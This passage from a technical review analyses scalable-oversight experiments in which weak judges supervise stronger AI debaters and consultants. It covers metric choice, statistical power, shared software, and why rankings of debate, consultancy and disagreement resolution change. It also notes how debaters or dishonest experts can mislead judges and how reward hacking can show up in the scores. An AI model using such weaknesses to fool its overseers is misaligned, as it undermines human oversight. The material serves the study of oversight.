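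Engels and colleagues then used the fitted slopes to estimate how the chance of success changes with the gap. They assumed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. For each total gap, they calculated the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

Estimated success generally fell as the gap grew. At a gap of 400 general points, it was 51.7% for debate, the highest of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, and 9.4% for a simulated wargame, the lowest. These figures do not show that debate is the safest of the four, because a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. They point this out, and their curve for debate levels off near 50%, so at a gap of 400 points the judge does little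 better than guessing.

The estimate also goes beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the experiment were 274 points apart, so no pair came close to a gap of 400. It also assumes that the sloping lines continue indefinitely, although the researchers' own model allows for them to flatten at the top. If judges stop improving at some level of ability, a long chain of oversight would do worse than the estimate. If debaters reach their limit first, it might do better. The data don't show which is more likely.

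### What the curves cannot show

In the curves from Khan, Kenton and Engels and their colleagues, the debaters differed in the underlying model, the number of drafts or the use of revision. None were trained to win debates. Choosing the best of 16 drafts produces the kind of argument the same model would write about once in 16 attempts. Training can make a model regularly use arguments it would otherwise almost never produce, including ones that exploit a weakness in the judge.

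The two kinds of persuasiveness seem to have different effects, though the evidence is limited. Kenton and colleagues' best-of-four selection raised the debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that using more than 16 drafts did not increase persuasiveness further, although they had also changed another sampling setting for that test. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater until it won 82.5% of its debates against its earlier self, a lead of roughly 270 Elo points. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which is encouraging but small for such a large increase in persuasiveness. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Ansh Radhakrishnan made the only earlier attempt to train debaters for scalable oversight, in 2023, and did not find that better debaters made judges more accurate.

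Part of the debaters' advantage with correct answers may come from honesty training rather than from the truth being easier to defend. A model that argued equally well for correct and incorrect answers would not have this advantage, however high its overall rating. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Extrapolation also assumes that a wider gap causes more of the same problems, which Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn may be wrong. Their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data. People overseeing a superhuman system, or a trusted model overseeing a much stronger one, might face entirely different kinds of failure. If none of the related models tested can cause those failures, a trend line fitted to their accuracy won't show them.

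### A minimum grid

A useful experiment needs at least four debaters and three judges, with every judge assessing every debater's transcripts. At least two debaters should be stronger than all the judges on the questions used. The models should come from more than one developer, so that a judge's preference for related models does not look like an effect of strength. The experiment should test every pairing on both a hidden-text task and a full-view task, ideally with the same questions, as in the two versions of GPQA.

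With 400 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. One task then requires the following work:

| Part of the experiment | Sessions | Verdicts from three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater against a copy of itself | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| Each model as a consultant for both answers | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| Debaters against one another, on 100 questions with sides swapped | 1,200 | 3,600 |
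| Judges alone | None | 1,200 |

Debates between different models are for calculating Elo ratings, and debates between copies of the same model are for measuring accuracy. The two sets should use different questions. Judges should not question the consultants.

The main graph should plot judge accuracy against the debater's own accuracy on the questions, with one line for each judge and protocol. It should not use Elo ratings in place of debater accuracy, because ratings from different judges would put the lines on different scales. A horizontal line marking each judge's unaided accuracy shows whether a protocol helps that judge. Separate lines also show whether the best protocol depends on the judge. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that a cooperative alternative to debate helped only their weakest judge.

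A second graph should plot each debater's rating with correct answers minus its rating with incorrect ones against its overall rating. A falling line is an early warning because it means the debaters are improving faster at defending incorrect answers than correct ones. A third graph should show how much each protocol adds to the judge's unaided accuracy as the gap between judge and expert grows. For questions with two answers, the gap is the difference between the judge's and the expert's accuracy when each answers alone. For verdicts on one proposed answer, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest using the difference in how well the judge and expert recognise correct and incorrect answers.

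The grid can also test whether extrapolation works. Before running the strongest debater, the experimenter should fit a line to the results from the other three and write down the accuracy it predicts. If the line is wrong about the next model, there is little reason to trust it for models several generations ahead. The experimenter should then plot a debater trained to win on the same graph, with its own symbol. If judges are much less accurate with this debater than the line predicts, debaters that are only prompted or sampled are a poor guide to trained ones.

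## Scoring the protocols and running them in shared software

A full grid of experiments produces thousands of verdicts, which the experimenter must reduce to a score for each protocol. The choice of score can affect which protocol ranks first. In the earlier break-even example, judge accuracy was higher under consultancy than under debate once the consultant was right more than 73% of the time, although the judge's behaviour never changed.

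### A judge that accepts everything

Suppose an expert model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One judge accepts every answer. Another checks the answers and correctly judges three quarters of the right ones and three quarters of the wrong ones. A third decides by tossing a coin.

| | Accepts everything | Checks answers | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
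| Right answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The judge that checks nothing has higher accuracy because most of the answers are right, but the judge that checks does better on the other three measures.

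Besides macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, the table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth, from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{\text{right} \times \text{wrong} \times \text{accepted} \times \text{rejected}}}$$

The denominator uses the total numbers of right, wrong, accepted and rejected answers. For the judge that checks, MCC is 800 divided by about 1,908, or 0.42. For the judge that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which programs usually set to 0. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for their 2026 training experiment because it uses all four counts and can reveal a judge that has become too lenient or too harsh. They count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

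That definition needs care because MCC also depends on the share of answers that are right. If the expert model improved from 80% to 95% accuracy and the checking judge kept the same error rates, MCC would fall from 0.42 to 0.24 without any hacking. This effect can't explain the decline in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where the model's accuracy also fell, but it could mislead in an experiment where the model becomes nearly perfect. Youden's J avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. It is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

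Macro-F1 has its own weakness, which is that it favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. A researcher who had used accuracy in earlier work raised this objection in the comments under *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about their debate experiments. If half of all answers are right, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has 0.40, even though both are guessing. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer, debate might score higher on macro-F1 just by making them less likely to.

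The researchers accepted the point and recalculated their results. On the programming problems, random judges that accepted solutions as often as the larger Qwen pair's judge did would have scored 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points they had measured. They also reported the gap between debate and consultancy in accuracy and in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so it ranks protocols in the same order as Youden's J.

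| Expert model and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

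The same three pairs gain on every measure, so the objection does not overturn the result, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain is roughly half as large when measured by accuracy, because about three quarters of the solutions were correct and the improvement was mostly on the incorrect ones.

A single number can't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects, measured against known labels. It warns against using a reliability coefficient instead, because the coefficient depends partly on which answers the judge happened to score. A reader can calculate every measure in the first table from the two error rates and the share of correct answers.

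### Blind trust and the agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues begin their case against scoring protocols by judge accuracy with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the expert model picks an answer and the judge believes it with complete certainty. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so judge accuracy under OpenTrust would also be above 90%. That would beat any protocol in which a weak judge sometimes overrules a strong expert, although OpenTrust involves no oversight.

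Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution, a protocol in which two expert models discuss their differing answers and may change them. Average judge accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate. But when the experts reached agreement, GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often the experts settled on the correct answer. Always siding with the more accurate expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The protocol may be useful if experts are generally honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but its accuracy is little evidence of how well the judge could catch a dishonest expert.

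Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what an expert model earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the expert argues for it, and $p_F$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the expert argues for it. If a judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$. A positive ASD means the expert scores higher by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0.

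The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. In the example they add up to 1.4, because the judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. Simultaneous debate between copies of one model is an exception. Both answers have a defender in every session, and the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter is scoring. This makes $p_F$ equal to $1-p_T$, and the ASD becomes

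$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T},$$

which rises and falls with the probability the judge gives the truth. In this case, ASD and a score for the judge rank any two sessions the same way. In consultancy they can disagree.

The judge from the break-even example shows how much this matters. That judge believed the consultant 95% of the time when the consultant was right and 80% of the time when the consultant was wrong, and picked the right side in 75% of debates. Using these shares as probabilities gives

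$$\text{consultancy: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 0.17 \qquad \text{debate: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10.$$

Neither number depends on how often the consultant is right, so ASD favours debate even when judge accuracy favours consultancy. Accuracy is the relevant measure for getting correct answers from today's mostly honest models. ASD is more relevant to training, where it matters which behaviour the judge would reward.

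Experimenters using ASD must still choose a scoring rule. The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score, which squares the distance between a probability and the truth. Their printed formula simplifies to $2(p_T - p_F)$, which gives 0.30 for the consultancy above and 1.00 for the debate. When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a proposed answer, this is twice Youden's J, so the two approaches to scoring largely agree.

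However, the logarithmic and Brier versions can disagree. Suppose one protocol gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives 0.9 and 0.6. The logarithmic version scores the first higher (0.69 against 0.41) because it compares ratios, while the Brier version scores the second higher (0.6 against 0.2) because it compares differences. A paper that reports ASD should therefore name the version it uses.

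### How SOlib runs a protocol

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published their framework as a Python package called SOlib. In it, an expert model is a function that takes the conversation so far and an answer to defend, and returns text. A protocol is a class with a `run` method, which organises the conversation and returns the judge's probabilities. The package includes direct answering, consultancy, debate and Propaganda, a protocol in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and cannot ask questions. Propaganda is meant as a simple model of RLHF.

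A researcher adds a protocol by writing a new class. In simplified form, a protocol with one critique might look like this:

```python
class OneCritique(Protocol):
    def run(self, agent, question, answer_case):
        context = [question]
        context.append(agent(context, answer_case))  # case for one answer
        context.append(self.critic(context))         # critique of that case
        return self.judge(context, answer_case)      # judge's probabilities
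```

The researcher then calls the `experiment` method with expert models, a judge and a set of questions that each have a right and a wrong answer. Calculating ASD requires running the protocol twice on each question, once with the expert defending each answer. The framework also defines an expected judge score, which estimates how well the judge would do if the expert chose its side based on the reward for arguing each one. In the log version, with the settings used in the paper's trial, the expert in the example above would argue for the truth 54% of the time in consultancy and 75% in debate.

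This design makes it easy to swap one protocol for another while everything else stays the same, but the researcher still has to match the budgets for computation, turns and length. It is also built around two-answer questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the framework could be extended to answers with graded values, which summaries and other open-ended work would need.

### What the trial found

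The package's first trial used 100 questions from GSM8K, with wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers ran four versions each of consultancy and debate. The versions differed in the number of turns and in who spoke first or whether the debaters spoke at the same time. Both scores in the table use the Brier version, and higher is better.

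| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate scored highest, and the number of turns and the order of speaking made no significant difference. Its lead over the unaided judge is smaller than it may look from the raw scores. For simultaneous debate and for a judge working alone, this kind of ASD converts directly into the average probability the judge gives the right answer. That probability was about 81% for the judge alone and 85% to 86% with simultaneous debate, a gain of four or five points on 100 easy problems, which is modest evidence.

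More strikingly, Consultancy scored far below the unaided judge. The judge started with a fairly good idea of the answer, but talking with a consultant removed most of the advantage of telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because Propaganda, in which the judge asks no questions, did about as well as the judge alone.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts differed. The consultants' prompt told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. The experts in Propaganda received the debaters' prompt, which told them to argue as well as they could and to expect an opponent. The two protocols therefore differed both in how strongly they encouraged deception and in whether the judge could ask questions. Running both with the same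 prompt would separate these effects.

The researchers also tested whether telling the truth would earn expert models more reward as they became more capable. They measured capability by the expected agent score, the reward an expert could expect if it chose whichever side would earn it more, and found that debaters with higher scores also had a higher ASD. This seems to reverse an earlier result from the same group. Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) had reported in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate when the judge's only disadvantage was weaker reasoning.

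Part of the new trend may come from the measure. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, with the settings the researchers used, the log version of the expected agent score reduces to

$$p_T \log p_T + (1-p_T)\log(1-p_T).$$

This is the same for $p_T = 0.9$ and $p_T = 0.1$, so it measures the judge's confidence, not whether the judge is right. The Brier version has the same symmetry. If a judge that is usually right becomes more confident, the expected agent score and ASD will both rise, even if the judge picks the right answer no more often. The slopes are also uncertain because there are only five expert setups. For the four versions of consultancy, they ranged from −7.2 to +6.8.

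A more basic limitation of ASD in any experiment is that the experts lie because a prompt tells them to, while the models they stand in for lie for reasons of their own. A model that has practised deceiving a judge might be far more convincing than Claude 3.5 Sonnet following instructions, and the experiment would then underestimate $p_F$. ASD is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well. A protocol that rarely rewards lying could still fail badly if it does so on the one question where a single bad answer does lasting harm.

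### Other code and data

Most later experiments have used their own software. The most complete recent release is from Elasky and colleagues, who extended debate code that Samuel Arnesen wrote at New York University. It includes the prompts, the settings for each run, the output of each round, and scripts that rebuild the tables and figures from that output. It also includes checksums, short codes that change if a file changes, so readers can confirm that the prompts and questions are the ones used in the paper.

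Saved transcripts let researchers change only the judge or its prompt, as Elasky and colleagues did, without paying to run the debates again. Other people can also use them to recalculate the results with their preferred measure, which would have settled the argument about macro-F1 without anyone having to ask the authors.

Carro and colleagues also published their code and data. Their dataset is useful for testing how a judge's prior beliefs affect a protocol, because every item links its two specific statements to a true and a false general belief. Jiang and colleagues published the code for disagreement resolution, which they tested on 620 questions where two expert models gave different answers. Khan and colleagues' older code includes a script for a small version of their experiment, and another researcher has used it for a partial replication with GPT-4 Turbo.

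Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is harder to repeat because its mathematics problems and training algorithm are proprietary, although the paper includes the prompts and describes the training procedure.

*Synthetic scalable oversight* uses a package called AgoraForge. Language models are expensive to train under many protocols, so the paper replaces them with neural networks of fewer than 10,000 parameters that act in an artificial world. In its proposed version of debate, this world is a network of linked claims. Debaters reveal claims one at a time, and the protocol works if the judge reaches the same conclusion from the revealed claims as it would from the whole network. Such worlds can be far larger than any problem with a known answer, and dozens of training runs take minutes.

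So far, the researchers have tested AgoraForge only on ways of rewarding agents that prove theorems together. A search through about 4,000 reward rules found one that beat their hand-designed rules. They have not run the debate version, and its results would depend on how closely the artificial claims resemble real arguments. They consider making the networks realistic the hardest part.

A judge may reject a wrong program because of a bug the critic invented, and every measure in this section would count that verdict as a success. But a judge that is right for the wrong reason is less likely to be right next time. Experimenters could detect these cases with data on where each error is. McAleese and colleagues collected programs with added bugs and descriptions of those bugs, so an experimenter can check whether the judge's stated reason matches the real error. It would be useful to report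 the share of correct rejections in which the judge gave a correct reason.

These projects have not produced a common ranking. Carro and Jiang and their colleagues report judge accuracy, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, and Kenton and colleagues report MCC and the trained model's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues mention ASD in their review of earlier work but score their own participants by accuracy. None of these studies submits its results to a shared leaderboard. A public repository may also have stopped working, since hosted models disappear and their interfaces change. Before building on one, it is worth checking when its code last changed and reproducing one published number.

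### What a shared release should contain

1. The questions, with the right and wrong answers, where they came from, their licences and any corrections to the answer key.
2. The exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, the sampling settings and every prompt, including those for the baselines.
3. Complete transcripts, with discarded drafts, the judge's raw replies and the questions the researchers excluded.
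4. The judge's probability for each answer on each question, not only the final verdict. On two-answer tasks, this should cover sessions in which the expert defends the right answer and sessions in which it defends the wrong one.
5. The four counts in the first table of this section, separately for every protocol and judge.
6. Tokens, turns and judging time for each session.
7. Tests of the judge's biases. Yang and colleagues measured how much harmless padding influences a judge. Their score fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so even the better judges were not immune.
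8. Code that rebuilds every table from the saved files, including the margins of error.

Margins of error should be calculated with the question as the unit, because sessions on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Elasky and colleagues did this with a paired bootstrap. They drew a new sample of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the difference between two protocols on that sample, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Kenton and colleagues treated several solutions to the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes their estimated probability that debate beat the baseline too high.

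A leaderboard built on such releases should include OpenTrust and direct answering as permanent entries, since both require almost no resources to run. If OpenTrust comes first, the leaderboard is ranking expert models by how often they are right. A protocol that scores below direct answering is making its judge worse.

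## Reading a ranking that changes between settings

Published comparisons often disagree about which protocol is best. Some disagreements reflect real differences between tasks, judges or baselines, while others appear only because the samples were too small to tell two protocols apart. It makes sense to check whether the samples were large enough first, because that takes only a little arithmetic.

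### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the same judge answers the same 128 questions once with debate and once with consultancy. On most questions, both verdicts are right or both are wrong, so these questions don't help to separate the protocols. Let $d$ be the share of the $n$ questions on which only one of the two verdicts is right. If the protocols are about equally good and $d$ is 20%, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is

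$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{128}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. A measured lead of 5 points would be compatible with debate being 3 points worse or 13 points better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ of 3 points, the experimenter needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.20}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

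questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gets 969 for the same 3 points, but his example uses graded scores, which vary less than right-or-wrong verdicts.

Few debate experiments are this large. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, so their five full-view text tasks had only 640 in total. With $d$ at 20%, 640 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. Their conclusion that debate had a small benefit or none on those tasks is therefore as precise as the data allow.

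Repeating each question can help if the answers vary from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For debate, each repeat needs a new debate, because judging an old transcript again doesn't measure how much the debates themselves vary.

### Comparing the protocols question by question

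The calculation above is a paired comparison, which relies on both protocols being tested on the same questions. A reader who has only two accuracy figures, say 75% each, has to treat them as separate samples. The margin of error on 128 questions then rises from 8 points to almost 11, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,300 questions per protocol. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it gives more statistical power from the same data. Readers need the verdict on every question to make that comparison, which is a good reason to publish them.

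For right-or-wrong verdicts, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the questions on which the protocols differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In the example, the protocols differ on about 26 questions. If debate is right on 16 of these and consultancy on 10, debate leads by 4.7 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time (p = 0.33). The split would need to be at least 19 to 7, a lead of 9.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

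These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage usually aren't, because a judge who misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading comprehension set, and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. QuALITY also has several questions per story. Kenton and colleagues averaged the results from the two answer orders of each question before calculating their margins, but treated different questions as independent, so their margins for QuALITY may be too narrow.

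The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct margins of error would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A study with two or three protocols, several judges and several tasks produces dozens of comparisons. Even with no real differences, 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. A reader who looks only for reversals will tend to find ones that arose by chance.

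Holm's method corrects p-values by sorting them from smallest to largest, then multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. No adjusted value may fall below the one before it. Kenton and colleagues found only one significant gain for debate over direct answering on full-view tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the judge (p = 0.037). That comparison included four judges. Even if the two judges that did worse with debate had smaller p-values, Holm's method would double this one to 0.074, which is no longer significant.

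By contrast, the improvement among Carro and colleagues' human judges remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The judges corrected 19 answers and made 4 new errors, for which McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.003. Holm's method raises this to the 0.028 that the researchers report.

The correction should cover every comparison the researchers made, not just the ones they want to report. By default, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, tests every pair of models and adjusts all the p-values together. Elasky and colleagues grouped their tests into declared families and corrected within each. This is reasonable if researchers choose the families before seeing the results.

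### Testing the reversal itself

Suppose one paper finds that debate leads consultancy by 9 points and another finds that it trails by 1, each on 128 questions. The papers may not disagree, even though only the first result is significant, because the 10-point difference between the results has a margin of error of about 11 points. That margin combines the uncertainty of both experiments. Showing that a protocol's lead changes by 3 points between two settings would take about 3,500 questions in each.

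In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved people's accuracy by 18.8 points more than consultancy did. For Claude Sonnet 4 with no assigned belief, the advantage was 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that people benefit from debate and that debate does not outperform consultancy with this model. Both statements describe their data, but a direct test of whether debate's advantage differs between people and Claude gives p ≈ 0.07. On final accuracy, debate led by 8.9 points for people and 2.4 for Claude, and the 6.5-point difference between those leads has a margin of error of about 17 points. People and models may well rank these protocols differently, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

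### When debate came last

In a study by Jiang and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, debate did worse than the two protocols it was compared with, which seems to contradict much of the earlier work. The published averages hide several different results, so the study is a good test of how to read a ranking.

The researchers had two expert models independently answer difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. They kept the 620 questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The experts were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 for 367 of these questions, and two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, for the other 253. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B.

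In debate, each expert defended its original answer for five rounds. In double consultancy, each expert argued for five turns without seeing the other's arguments. The researchers' own protocol, disagreement resolution, let the experts change their answers. At each turn, an expert read the other's answer and reasoning, listed every point of conflict, said which side had the stronger argument on each, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when the experts agreed or after five turns, and the judge then gave a verdict.

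| Expert models | Better expert's first answer | Judge alone | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |

The order in the last row holds only for the second pair of experts, GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy came first, entirely because of Humanity's Last Exam. On the 88 questions from that exam, judges were right about 57% of the time with double consultancy and 38% with disagreement resolution. With GLM and Kimi, disagreement resolution led on the same exam, by 61% to 53%.

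Disagreement resolution's lead over debate is better established. Disagreement resolution scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, judge and expert pair, and in eight of these the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Debate scored higher in the other two, by 3.6 and 6.8 points, but these results could be due to chance. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, but chance would very rarely produce eight significant results in the same direction.

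The pairing also has a small flaw. In one combination, 6 of 72 debates failed to finish, and the researchers calculated accuracy only on completed cases. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing protocols only on questions with valid results under all of them. The 6 missing debates can't explain the result, because disagreement resolution led by 24.5 points in that combination.

### A coin toss would have matched debate

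The judge was right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% with debate, but that gap of almost 30 points isn't a reliable measure of how much debate helped. The unaided judge chose from all the options, while a judge who read a debate effectively chose between the experts' two answers. Exactly one of those answers was right, so a coin toss would have scored 50%. In 7 of the 12 combinations, judges scored below 50% with debate.

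The apparent gain therefore comes from eliminating the other options, which the researchers did by selecting questions on which one of the two experts was right. The arguments added nothing on average. A fair baseline would show the judge the two answers without arguments, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one. Double consultancy gained 7 points over a coin toss. Always trusting the better expert in each pair, which was Claude or Kimi on all three datasets, would have gained 14.6.

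Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally did better than double consultancy. Disagreement resolution did score higher in 9 of the 12 combinations, but debate scored lower than double consultancy in 8.

### A score that hardly depends on the judge

With disagreement resolution, the judge had almost nothing to decide. The experts still disagreed at the end in only 12 of 619 completed cases, and when they agreed, GPT-4o mini almost always adopted their answer. The judge's accuracy is therefore approximately

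$$P(\text{experts agree on the right answer}) + q \times P(\text{experts still disagree}),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the judge picks the right expert when they still disagree. With GPT-4o and Claude, the experts still disagreed in 2 of 367 cases. Replacing a judge who tosses a coin with a perfect one would raise the score by only 0.3 points. With GLM and Kimi, it would add 2 points. In debate, the same change of judge would raise the score from 50% to 100%.

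With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts on Humanity's Last Exam, the two agreed on the wrong answer in about 60% of cases, although one of them had always started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. A weak judge offers little protection from it, because two strong models present the judge with the same answer and no argument for the other side.

One of their additional experiments does show that the discussions were useful beyond making the weaker expert defer to the stronger one. They removed questions until each expert in a pair had started with the right answer about half the time, so that always trusting the same one would score only 50%. On this balanced set, disagreement resolution averaged 58.8%, compared with 42.4% for debate, and led in 11 of 12 combinations. This is the study's strongest evidence for the new protocol, but it concerns how well the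 experts reason together, and we can learn little from it about oversight by the judge.

The same formula explains why the order might change with stronger judges. A better judge can benefit more from a debate, while the score for disagreement resolution hardly changes, so debate should overtake it at some point. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and sorted the judges on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones.

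There are too few data to locate that point. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B ranked above GPT-4o mini because it answered 33 of 126 questions correctly and GPT-4o mini answered 31. Guessing would produce about the same scores. If the two protocols gave different results on 30% of the 367 questions, the margin of error would be between 5 and 6 points, larger than either of debate's leads.

Jiang and colleagues assume honest experts, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is dishonest. This is doubtful when only one expert is dishonest. In disagreement resolution, the dishonest expert can refuse to change its answer until the honest one gives in, and the judge will then almost certainly accept the false answer. In a debate, the honest expert cannot give in, so the judge at least hears the case for the truth. Jiang and colleagues' judges could do little with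 that case, but a better judge might do more.

### Rankings that moved

The table below lists one example for each kind of setting that can change a ranking. In some examples the ranking reverses, while in others a lead only shrinks.

| Setting | Two conditions | Change | Likely cause | How firmly shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Hidden text, then full view (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Debate's lead over the judge alone mostly disappears | The judge no longer depends on the debaters for evidence | Fairly firm for the smaller lead; debate went from helping to harming only when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself |
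| Baseline | Assigned consultancy, then open consultancy, on hidden texts (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Debate leads, then consultancy leads | The consultant is right 88% of the time instead of 50% | Firm; the debates were the same, and the arithmetic predicts the change |
| Judge | People, then Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate's lead over assigned consultancy shrinks | The model already knew most of the answers | Weak; p ≈ 0.07 for the difference |
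| Measure | All questions, then only those the expert got wrong (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | On hidden texts, open consultancy leads, then open debate leads | Judges accept most of what a lone consultant says | Firm for these models; the verdicts were the same |
| Budget | A single answer, then a vote of equal effort (Wen and colleagues' recursive critiques) | The lead of critiques of critiques shrinks from 16 points to 4.5 | Much of the gain came from having more people work on the question | Fairly firm; the lead shrank on all five question sets, with 64 questions each |
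| Experts | GPT-4o and Claude, then GLM and Kimi, on Humanity's Last Exam (Jiang and colleagues) | Double consultancy leads by 19 points, then disagreement resolution leads by 8 | The first pair often agreed on the wrong answer | Moderate; the change is large, but the questions differed and the example was picked after the results were known |

The two best-supported reversals, which came from changing the baseline and the measure, are also the easiest to explain, because only the selection or scoring of the transcripts differed. Debate beat open consultancy in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, so the baseline reversal does not mean that open consultancy always wins.

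Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison that used equal budgets. In it, Huang and colleagues found that when several models debate to improve their own answers, they do no better than a majority vote among the same number of responses. That kind of debate has no separate judge, so the result may not apply to oversight.

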